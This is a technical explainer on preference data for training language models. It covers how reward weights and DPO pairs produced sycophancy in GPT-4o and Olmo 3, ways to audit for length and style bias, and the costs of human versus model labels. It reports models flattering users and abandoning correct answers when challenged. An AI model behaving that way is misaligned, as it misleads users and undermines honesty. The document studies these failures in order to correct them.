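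A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, while the flattering answer scores 3 points higher on user ratings. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.9 to 0.7.

OpenAI's account is an early assessment and doesn't compare results from training with and without the ratings, so how much the ratings contributed is unknown. Memory is a plausible second cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points without further training.

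The release tests missed the problem partly because they had a similar bias. The trial with a small group of users relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, all of which can favour an agreeable model. None of OpenAI's release checks tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company put more weight on the positive figures. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier statement, described the mistake as focusing too much on short-term feedback.

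### Auditing 1,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs, and the longer response won 640 of them. Always guessing the longer response would predict 64% of the labels correctly. The standard error is 1.5 points, so the difference from 50% is clearly not chance. But longer responses may win because they are better, so the count alone can't establish a bias toward length.

Next, the developer compares pairs of similar quality. This requires a measure of quality that length does not influence much, such as a separate check of each response for errors and missing steps. The results might look like this.

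| Quality | Pairs | Longer response won | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response better | 400 | 340 | 85% |
| About equal | 400 | 240 | 60% |
| Shorter response better | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 640 | 64% |

Without a length bias, the middle row should be close to 50%. It is 60%, with a standard error of about 2.4 points. The outer rows are also consistent with a length bias, since annotators chose the better response in 85% of pairs when it was longer and in only 70% when it was shorter.

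In log-odds, these figures give the longer response an advantage of roughly 0.4 from length alone, while a clear difference in quality is worth roughly 1.3. Without the length advantage, the longer response would have about 557 wins. By this rough estimate, about 57 of its 140 wins beyond an even split reflect better answers, and about 83 reflect a preference for length.

The third step is to check whether other surface features predict the labels. The developer trains a small classifier on the differences between the two responses in length, headings, bullet points, bold text, hedging phrases and opening words, but not content. The developer must keep pairs from the same prompt together when splitting the data for training and testing. If the classifier predicts 68% of held-out labels and a full reward model predicts 74%, surface features alone account for 18 of the 24 points above guessing.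 Some of those 18 points may reflect quality, so the developer should also test the classifier on the 400 evenly matched pairs. Accuracy well above 50% there is a stronger sign that annotators rewarded style. A single formatting habit can reveal which response was chosen, as in the fixed model pairs that Curci and colleagues studied.

Finally, someone has to read a sample of the pairs. The most useful are the 60 in which a longer but worse response won and the 60 in which a shorter but worse response won. The equal counts are misleading, because the first group is 30% of its row and the second only 15%. The reader should get these pairs shuffled together with some random ones, and write down which response is better before seeing the labels. If the longer responses contain a necessary warning that the quality check missed, the estimate of the bias was too high.

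An audit for sycophancy works the same way, but someone must also judge whether the user's claim was right. For a more direct test, the developer can cut filler from the longer answer, or remove "You're absolutely right" from the start of a response, and ask new annotators to compare the pair again. This shows whether that feature changed the choice.

### When no single pair shows the problem

All these checks can miss a problem that isn't visible in the pairs, and Blank and colleagues found one. They asked versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different messages, such as "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% of the time after DPO, and the rate stayed at 32% through the last stage of training.

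An audit of the DPO data for agreement with users would have found nothing wrong. Only 4% of the 260,000 pairs were conversations with more than one turn, and only 11 pairs involved a user correcting a fact. In those 11, both responses did what the user asked. A model judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one response endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time.

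For about half the pairs, the developers marked a response from Qwen3 32B as chosen over one from Qwen3 0.6B without judging either. This is the fixed-pair method from delta learning. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. None of the labels came from humans. Training on the fixed pairs alone raised the switching rate to 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for the judged pairs, so Blank and colleagues tried other pairs of models on the same prompts.

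| Chosen / rejected responses from | Switching rate of these two models | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B / 0.6B | 13.6% / 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 32B | 0.6% / 13.6% | 0.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B / 32B | 46.4% / 27.1% | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B / 7B | 27.1% / 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 14B / 4B | 5.3% / 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3 4B / 14B | 6.7% / 5.3% | 6.6% |

Reversing the labels on the original pair reversed the effect. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two source models' switching rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. The team's explanation is that DPO teaches the policy the difference between the source models, including differences that aren't visible in any single response. The OLMo 2 rows support this, because the smaller model was more sycophantic in that pair and choosing its responses produced the higher switching rate.

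The two bottom rows fit less well. Qwen3 14B gave in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing its responses doubled the rate at which the policy gave in. The policy may also have picked up some other difference between larger and smaller Qwen models, perhaps a greater tendency to revise an answer.

Reversing the labels didn't fix the problem either. Training on the reversed labels lowered the model's accuracy on the full MMLU test to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original labels, partly because many of its replies contained no readable choice. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model with reversed labels still gave in 81.7% of the time. Olmo 3 already gave in to those challenges 97.5% of the time before DPO, so it had little room to get worse, and it gave in 96.7% of the time after.

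Removing as many as 60,000 suspicious pairs barely changed the switching rate. The team had ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between each pair's responses, measured inside the model, matched the change that DPO had made to the model's behaviour. In earlier work, the same method had removed 63% of another unwanted behaviour. Training on 75,000 randomly selected fixed pairs was enough to raise the switching rate to 31.1%. Almost any large sample contained the signal that led to switching, so no small set of bad examples was responsible.

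Reading pairs one at a time therefore isn't enough to approve a dataset. The developer also has to train a model on it, test that model for specific behaviours, and compare it with the SFT model. The trial must be large enough to reveal a change. Training on 10,000 of the fixed pairs raised the rate only from 12.5% to 14.3%, which would be easy to overlook, while 50,000 pairs raised it to 27.3%. Testing the models that write the responses takes even fewer resources and can happen before anyone collects a label.

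Nobody has shown the same effect with human labels. It could occur if annotators consistently preferred the responses of models that happened to be more sycophantic. A developer who records which model wrote each response can check for this by comparing the models' average switching rate over the chosen responses with the average over the rejected ones. A large difference is a reason to run the training trial.

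### Comparing the remedies

Clearer guidelines cost the least, but there is little evidence that they work. HelpSteer3 had a rule on length, yet the resulting reward model was still sensitive to length. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest more representative annotators and more varied responses, partly because Community Alignment showed so little preference for agreement. That dataset also had different prompts, people and source models, so its result doesn't show which difference was responsible. A developer can test a guideline by giving the same pairs to two similar groups of annotators and showing the new rule to only one group.

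Balancing the pairs corrects a known bias after the data is collected. In the 1,000-pair example, discarding wins for longer responses until longer and shorter responses had 360 wins each would overcorrect, because the longer response was better more often. It is better to balance only the 400 evenly matched pairs. The longer response won 240 of these, and giving each of those pairs a weight of two thirds makes them count as much as the 160 that the shorter response won. Pairs in which a clearly worse response won need new labels.

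Relabelling has worked for a bias that appears strongly in a few pairs. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels in which voters had preferred unsafe content to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original labels picked the safe response on 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety questions, where random guessing would score 25%. A model trained with 1,000 labels reversed scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on the other parts of the test. That is still a low score, and the method replaces the voters' preference with the developer's, which is easier to defend for dangerous requests than for jokes or bullet points.

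Length-normalised losses address the advantage that long responses get from a sum over tokens. SimPO, for example, scores a response by its average log-probability per token:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. In the earlier example, the 400-token and 100-token responses would now gain equally. If annotators themselves preferred longer answers, however, the labels still say so. Nor does the change protect against other biases. In Blank and colleagues' tests, SimPO raised Olmo 3's switching rate to 39.2%, and the five other preference losses they tried also did at least as much damage as DPO. SFT on the chosen responses alone raised it to 21.3%.

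A corrected reward model can handle several known biases together. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, measure features such as length, tone and sycophancy for each response, either with simple counts or with a model judge. They then change the reward-model loss to

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l) - \lambda_1 K\big) + \lambda_2 \sum_j \text{corr}(r_\phi, f_j)^2.$$

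The number $K$ is close to 1 when the two responses have similar surface features and falls towards 0 as those features diverge. Pairs with similar features therefore need a wider reward gap, so the reward model has to learn more from them. The second term penalises any correlation between the reward and a feature $f_j$ within a training batch. The two $\lambda$ values set the strength of each correction.

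Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar data and policies that depend less on these shortcuts. But the correlation penalty reduces a feature's influence even when the feature is a good reason to prefer a response. In the 1,000 pairs, longer responses were better twice as often as shorter ones, and a reward model forced to ignore length entirely would lose that information. The developer also has to name each feature in advance, so the method can't be used for a signal like the one in Olmo 3's data. Changing the source of the responses had a larger effect there. With Tülu 3's original preference data, which came from many models and a judge, DPO lowered the switching rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but took the responses from the two Qwen models, the rate rose to 27.0% instead.

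## Human labels, model labels, and how many to buy

Model judges now label much of the open preference data, mainly because their labels cost little. Human labels are worth the extra money where a judge's choices differ systematically from people's, and a developer has to buy some human labels to find those cases.

### Comparing prices

Published prices come in different units. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) paid for GPT-4o labels on school maths problems and collected prices for human labels from earlier studies. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a price range for the annotators who compared responses for Skywork AI's reward models.

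| Who labels | Published price | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school maths | $0.0011 | One preference pair |
| GPT-4o, Tülu 3 | About $10,000 | Scores for the answers to 271,000 prompts |
| Skywork's annotators | $0.10 to $0.70 | One preference pair |
| Google Cloud's annotation service | $0.67 | One comparison |
| Experts for Multimodal RewardBench | $250 | One hour |

The Tülu 3 total is about 3.7 cents a prompt, more than 30 times the $0.0011 price of a maths pair. At the $2.50 per million tokens that Raghavendra and colleagues quote, $0.0011 pays for only 440 tokens, enough for a short sum and two brief solutions. Human prices also vary with the amount of work involved. Skywork's annotators took between ten seconds and five minutes on a pair, while an expert who needs 12 minutes costs $50 each time. Some of Skywork's authors also labelled pairs without pay, so the figures may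 be lower than the work was worth.

A cheap label can still be poor value if it is often wrong. At a price $c$ and a random error rate $\varepsilon$, the equivalent of one clean label costs about

$$\frac{c}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}.$$

Suppose a person charges $0.67 per label and errs on 16% of pairs, while a model judge costs $0.04 and errs on 25%. The equivalent of one error-free label then costs $1.45 from the person and $0.16 from the judge. If the judge's errors are random, it costs about a ninth as much as the person. But if it picks the longer response whenever two answers are close, buying more of its labels repeats the same error.

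### What agreement with people can hide

Developers usually check a model judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs, the longer response is worse in 100. Each person mislabels a random tenth of all the pairs, while the judge mislabels only the 100 in which the longer response is worse.

The person and the judge are each right 90% of the time. Two people agree on 82% of the pairs. A person and the judge also agree on 82%: 810 of the ordinary pairs, and the 10 difficult pairs in which the person also wrongly picks the longer response. The agreement rate therefore doesn't distinguish the judge from another person, even though people label 90 of the 100 difficult pairs correctly and the judge gets them all wrong. Those pairs could teach a reward model that longer isn't always better. Comparing the judge with a second judge that has the same bias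 wouldn't reveal these errors either, because the two would agree on every pair.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, measured agreement among three doctoral students and six models on 300 pairs of Chinese responses. The students agreed with one another on 77% to 80% of pairs, and the models agreed with one another on 90% to 96%. Agreement between a student and a model ranged from 74% to 90%.

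Independent errors would produce nearly the same agreement figures, so the high agreement among models doesn't establish that they share errors. If errors are independent, the earlier formula for converting agreement into accuracy gives 88% for the average student and 96% for the average model. A student and a model would then agree on 85% of pairs, close to the 83% observed. The models may have been unusually accurate, or they may have made the same mistakes. To find out which, someone has to read the pairs where the models agree with one another but not with the students.

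Agreement also depends on whose labels the judge is compared with. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, had models relabel pairs from three datasets. Qwen3 14B matched 89.9% of the labels in Nectar and 71.2% in UltraFeedback, but only 47.2% in HH-RLHF, slightly worse than guessing. GPT-4 labelled the first two datasets and people labelled the third, so some of the high agreement may come from one model reproducing another's choices. HH-RLHF labels are also harder to match because the annotators reportedly agreed with one another only about 63% of the time.

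Model judges often favour the response in a particular position, but this bias is easy to correct. Jin and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the scores. Swapping the order does not correct a preference for longer responses or a familiar style.

Galatolo and Beloucif also found indirect evidence that judges may be less reliable for people whose tastes differ from those in common training data. They used PRISM, a dataset with a varied group of participants. In a base model, the average internal activations for chosen and rejected responses differed clearly, but in the post-trained version the difference shrank or disappeared. They measured only activations here, so a post-trained model might still label such pairs well when asked directly.

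### Model judges with human examples

Liu and colleagues combined human and model labels on a large scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used fewer than 20 annotators over about nine months. In the first stage, they repeated three steps eight times:

1. Train a reward model on pairs labelled by models, then test it on pairs labelled by people.
2. Search the remaining pairs for ones similar to those the reward model got wrong or was unsure about.
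3. Have several strong models label the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

The second step fetches extra pairs where the reward model is weak. For each pair, it fetches eight similar ones if the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the human choice is 0.5 or less, and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, otherwise. For example, it fetches four for a pair with $p = 0.6$ and one for a pair with $p = 0.9$.

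The second stage needed no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs. They then used this model, the best reward model from the first stage, and the model judges to decide which of the remaining public labels to keep. In a sample, people agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models kept and with 92% of those they reversed.

To test whether people were necessary, the team ran the first stage again without human guidance. The table gives average scores on reward-model tests.

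| Treatment of the pairs | Starting data | After eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Human guidance, with labels judged wrong reversed and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Reversing labels without human guidance barely helped, ending at 74.5. The comparison may understate the value of human labels, because the unguided version used pairs that the original search had collected with the help of those labels.

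The annotators made the final decisions, but most of the benefit of their filtering depended on the help they had. In a separate test, the reward model started at 71.0. Filtering by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised its score by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points when annotators also had model-written notes on what a good answer needed, and to 3.2 points with the full procedure, which let them use search engines and the strongest available models. A developer who pays for quick, unaided comparisons should expect a smaller gain.

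The team's agreement figures are consistent with this. Models without human examples matched the human-checked labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people without model tools, and 93% and 84% for models with similar human examples. However, the reference labels came from people who used the full procedure, so the test favors methods that imitate those people.

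Models and people also seem to be good at different things. A group of strong models voting together beat Skywork's best reward model on two tests of correctness, by 89.6 to 87.2 and 87.8 to 83.4, but the reward model was better at predicting which responses Chatbot Arena visitors had preferred, by 79.8 to 75.7. Of the reward models that Liu and colleagues trained on individual public datasets, the one trained on 100,000 Arena votes predicted such votes best, with a score of 69.4. It scored only 58.4 on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can judge content regardless of style. A developer who buys human votes therefore also gets the voters' taste for style.

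The better reward models were also useful in training. After SFT, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 33.2 on four chat tests. Reinforcement learning raised that to 34.4 with the better of two older Skywork reward models and to 40.9 with the new one.

### Which pairs to send to people

A developer who can afford human labels for only some pairs must choose which pairs people will label. *RLTHF* first has a model label every pair, then trains a reward model on those labels. The reward model's scores help identify labels that are probably wrong, and people focus on those pairs before the next round.

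Miranda and colleagues' *Hybrid Preferences*, first released in 2024, instead chooses a whole mixture of human and model labels. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), the method predicts how well a reward model would perform after training on each candidate mixture, then picks one. Miranda and colleagues tested reward models and best-of-$N$ selection, so it is unclear whether the benefit carries over to DPO or reinforcement learning. *Who Should We Listen to More?* applies a similar idea to DPO. It uses human labels for the selected pairs and a model's estimated probabilities for the rest, so the model's uncertain labels can have less influence than its confident ones.

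People can also supply correct answers instead of comparisons. In *Labels or Preferences?*, Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) work out how to divide a fixed budget between the two. They prove that their method is optimal for estimating statistical quantities as the dataset grows, but training an assistant is a different problem.

Routing only the difficult pairs to people can miss confident mistakes. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the judge may have high confidence in its labels for the 100 it gets wrong, and a reward model trained on those labels will learn the same mistakes. Routing by either model's confidence would then not send those pairs to people. A developer should therefore also have people label a random sample. A sample of 250 would include about 25 of the problem pairs, and the human labels would differ from the judge's on most of them, which is enough for someone reading the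 disagreements to see the pattern.

Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on 500 labelled pairs, then used it to label 50,000 more pairs for DPO. On HH-RLHF, this beat DPO on the 500 original labels alone for four of the five models they tested. But with 2,500 original labels, ordinary DPO beat the probe method for all five. The extra 2,000 labels would cost $1,340 at $0.67 each, so the method makes most sense when a developer can't reach many people from the group whose preferences matter.

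The same experiment also compared human and model-generated labels on the same pairs. With all 50,000 pairs, DPO on the human labels beat DPO on the probe's labels for all five models. This isn't surprising, since the probe had matched the human labels only 57% to 62% of the time. Label smoothing narrowed the gap. For the smallest model, the version trained on human labels won 63% of comparisons without smoothing and 33% when $\varepsilon$ was set to 0.4, which is close to the probe's actual error rate.

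Galatolo and Beloucif recommend IPO, a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, as the method that best tolerates the probe's errors. But random labels beat the probe's labels under IPO for two of the five models, so a good result with IPO is weak evidence that the probe's labels were good. A model judge decided nearly all of these comparisons, which is another reason for caution, although a small human evaluation was consistent with the judge's results.

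### Expert subjects and licences

Liu and colleagues found that models with tools labeled mathematics and code faster and more reliably than their human annotators, because few of the annotators were specialists. For some pairs, the only practical alternative they saw was hiring experts. But a team that can't judge a pair can't check the model's label either. A reasonable compromise is to have experts label a small test set. At $50 a judgment, 100 pairs cost $5,000, and if the model judge agrees with the experts on 80 of them, the standard error is four percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a judge that fails on the subject, but not to choose between two good ones.

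Licences can rule out data that is otherwise suitable. Among the datasets that Raghavendra and colleagues used, HelpSteer2 has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, the Tülu 3 sets have ODC-By licences and GSM8K has an MIT licence. All three allow reuse, and the first two require attribution. Liu and colleagues combined more than 40 sources and recorded the origin and terms of each.

A dataset's licence may not be the only limit on its use. If a commercial model generated the responses or labels, its provider's terms may restrict using them to train other models. Vendors' contracts may also forbid releasing human labels, so a developer who plans to publish a dataset should check both sets of terms before paying for it.

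### What recent models use

None of the roughly 260,000 DPO pairs for Olmo 3's chat model has a human label. About 125,000 came from two fixed Qwen models, GPT-4.1 judged about another 125,000, and roughly 10,000 were multi-turn conversations. The pairs from the fixed models avoid the cost of a judge, but they have the weaknesses that Curci et al. and Blank et al. found.

For the reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues saved money by testing prompt mixtures with short answers first. They then had the reasoning versions of the Qwen models answer the prompts in the three best mixtures. The last stage of training, reinforcement learning, again used a model judge, with Qwen3 32B scoring chat responses from 0 to 1. General chat made up about a fifth of the 104,869 prompts in that stage. If a judge introduced a bias during DPO and the second judge shared it, reinforcement learning could make that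 bias stronger.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference shows that large human datasets are still useful, and Skywork's reward models fall between the two approaches. Raghavendra and colleagues note that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay for human annotation. Developers of closed models also rarely publish how many labels come from people and how many from models, or which label they use when the two disagree. Even OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update omits the weight given to users' ratings.

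### How many pairs are enough

Adding more data helps little if nobody has checked it. When Liu and colleagues added 12 million unfiltered pairs to their starting data, the resulting reward model was no better than the original. Combining nearly all the popular public datasets gave an average score of 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Conflicts between the datasets' labels may explain the lower score.

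After filtering, adding more data helped again. Scores rose through nearly every round of the human-guided process, and the largest gains came when the team extended the filtering to millions of pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model needed only about 290,000 of the filtered pairs, 1.8% of an early 16-million-pair mixture, to outperform the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Reproducing that result would cost a developer more than the price of 290,000 labels, because the process used to filter those pairs took months of human work to build.

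Selecting data can also improve a policy directly. Jin and colleagues generated prompts from a Chinese catalogue of university subjects, so that no field dominated, and reported better models than those trained on an open dataset 180 times larger. The comparison shows that size is a poor guide to a dataset's value, but it doesn't show what caused the improvement, because the prompts and responses differed as well as the number of examples.

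With DPO, adding pairs can make the model worse. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important, so they tuned the number of pairs along with the learning rate. One likely reason for the decline is that the policy changes during training, so the responses in the pairs become less like those it would generate. Another is that the loss keeps rewarding wider margins after the model has learned what is useful in the pairs.

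Before buying more data, a developer can estimate its value by training on random subsets of an eighth, a quarter and a half of the existing pairs, then on the full set. If the last doubling added two points, another doubling will probably add something. If the last doubling added less than the variation between repeated runs, the money should go to different prompts, fresher responses or better labels. Even when more data still helps, the gains usually shrink as the dataset grows. If the error falls in proportion to $n^{-0.2}$, where $n$ is the number of examples, halving it takes 32 times as much data.

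Liu and colleagues suggest a stopping rule of this kind, such as stopping when another million filtered pairs adds less than 0.3 points to the average test score. At their assumed price of one cent a pair, a developer following this rule would not pay $10,000 for a gain of less than 0.3 points. The right threshold depends on how much those points are worth to the developer. If the pairs are used to train a policy, the threshold should be based on tests of the policy itself.

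### Instruction answers or preference pairs

Raghavendra and colleagues used more than 1,000 training runs to study how to divide a budget between SFT and preference data. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters, each for a single task: summarising, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions or solving school maths problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, and SFT data made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of each budget.

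With fewer than 1,000 examples, using only instruction data worked best. With larger budgets, a larger share of preference data usually worked better. On three of the four tasks, training on 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT matched training on 20,000 examples with three quarters used for SFT.

Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often gave an answer with no working. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it sometimes wrote out steps but still didn't follow the required format. Moving a tenth of the budget to SFT largely fixed this and improved results on tests such as GSM8K by 15% to 20%. The SFT model was a better reference model for DPO because it already showed its working.

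These results assume that an instruction example and a preference pair cost the same. When GPT-4o produced the data, an instruction answer cost about twice as much as a preference label ($0.0023 against $0.0011). Published prices for human work suggest a ratio between one and two. The team also simulated instruction answers that cost between a fifth and ten times as much as a preference label. It was still best to spend most of a larger budget on preference data, unless instruction answers were much cheaper than preference labels.

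A general assistant may need a larger share of instruction data than these experiments suggest, because it has to learn the expected form of many kinds of answer. In mathematics, the best split of the budget was only modestly better than SFT alone. The team used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, so the best split might be different with full training.

### Dividing $20,000

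Suppose a small team wants to train an assistant for household repairs. It has a base model, plenty of prompts that users have agreed to share, and $20,000 for data. It expects to pay $1.00 for a human-written answer, $0.67 for a human comparison and $0.04 for a model judgment. The human prices come from the published figures for fairly simple tasks, and the model price is the Tülu 3 cost per prompt, rounded up. The budget excludes the cost of generating responses, which the team does on its own machines.

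| Purchase | Number | Unit price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction answers written by people | 4,000 | $1.00 | $4,000 |
| Test pairs with three human judgments each | 1,000 | $2.01 | $2,010 |
| Training pairs with one human judgment each | 12,000 | $0.67 | $8,040 |
| Training pairs labelled by a model judge | 50,000 | $0.04 | $2,000 |
| Held back for a second round | | | $3,950 |

The instruction answers make up a quarter of the 16,000 human training examples, in line with the split that worked well at similar sizes. The team should buy them first, since it needs an SFT model trained on them to generate responses worth comparing.

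The judge then labels the same 1,000 test pairs, and the team sorts its disagreements with the human majority by type of request. If the judge does well on facts about boilers but tends to choose longer answers to simple questions, the team can send more of the simple questions to people. About 3,000 of the 12,000 human training pairs should still be a random sample, to catch confident mistakes where the team didn't think to look. If the judge does badly on every type of request, the team should change its instructions, give it human examples or try another judge before ordering 50,000 labels.

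The money held back pays for about 5,900 human comparisons of the trained model's new responses, and for bad batches and revised guidelines, which budgets tend to leave out. Published examples can be optimistic about costs. Liu and colleagues propose spending $50,000 on 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 model labels at $0.05 each, and automatic filtering of several million pairs at $0.01 each. The labels alone would use up the $50,000, leaving nothing for the filtering.

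A different price or budget would change the plan. If only a qualified electrician could compare the answers, at $50 a comparison, $8,040 would buy 160 training pairs. The team would do better to spend that money on a test set and on examples for the model judge's prompt, and let the model judge label the rest. With a budget of $1,000 instead of $20,000, the team should buy instruction answers and use public preference data if it wants to run DPO at all.
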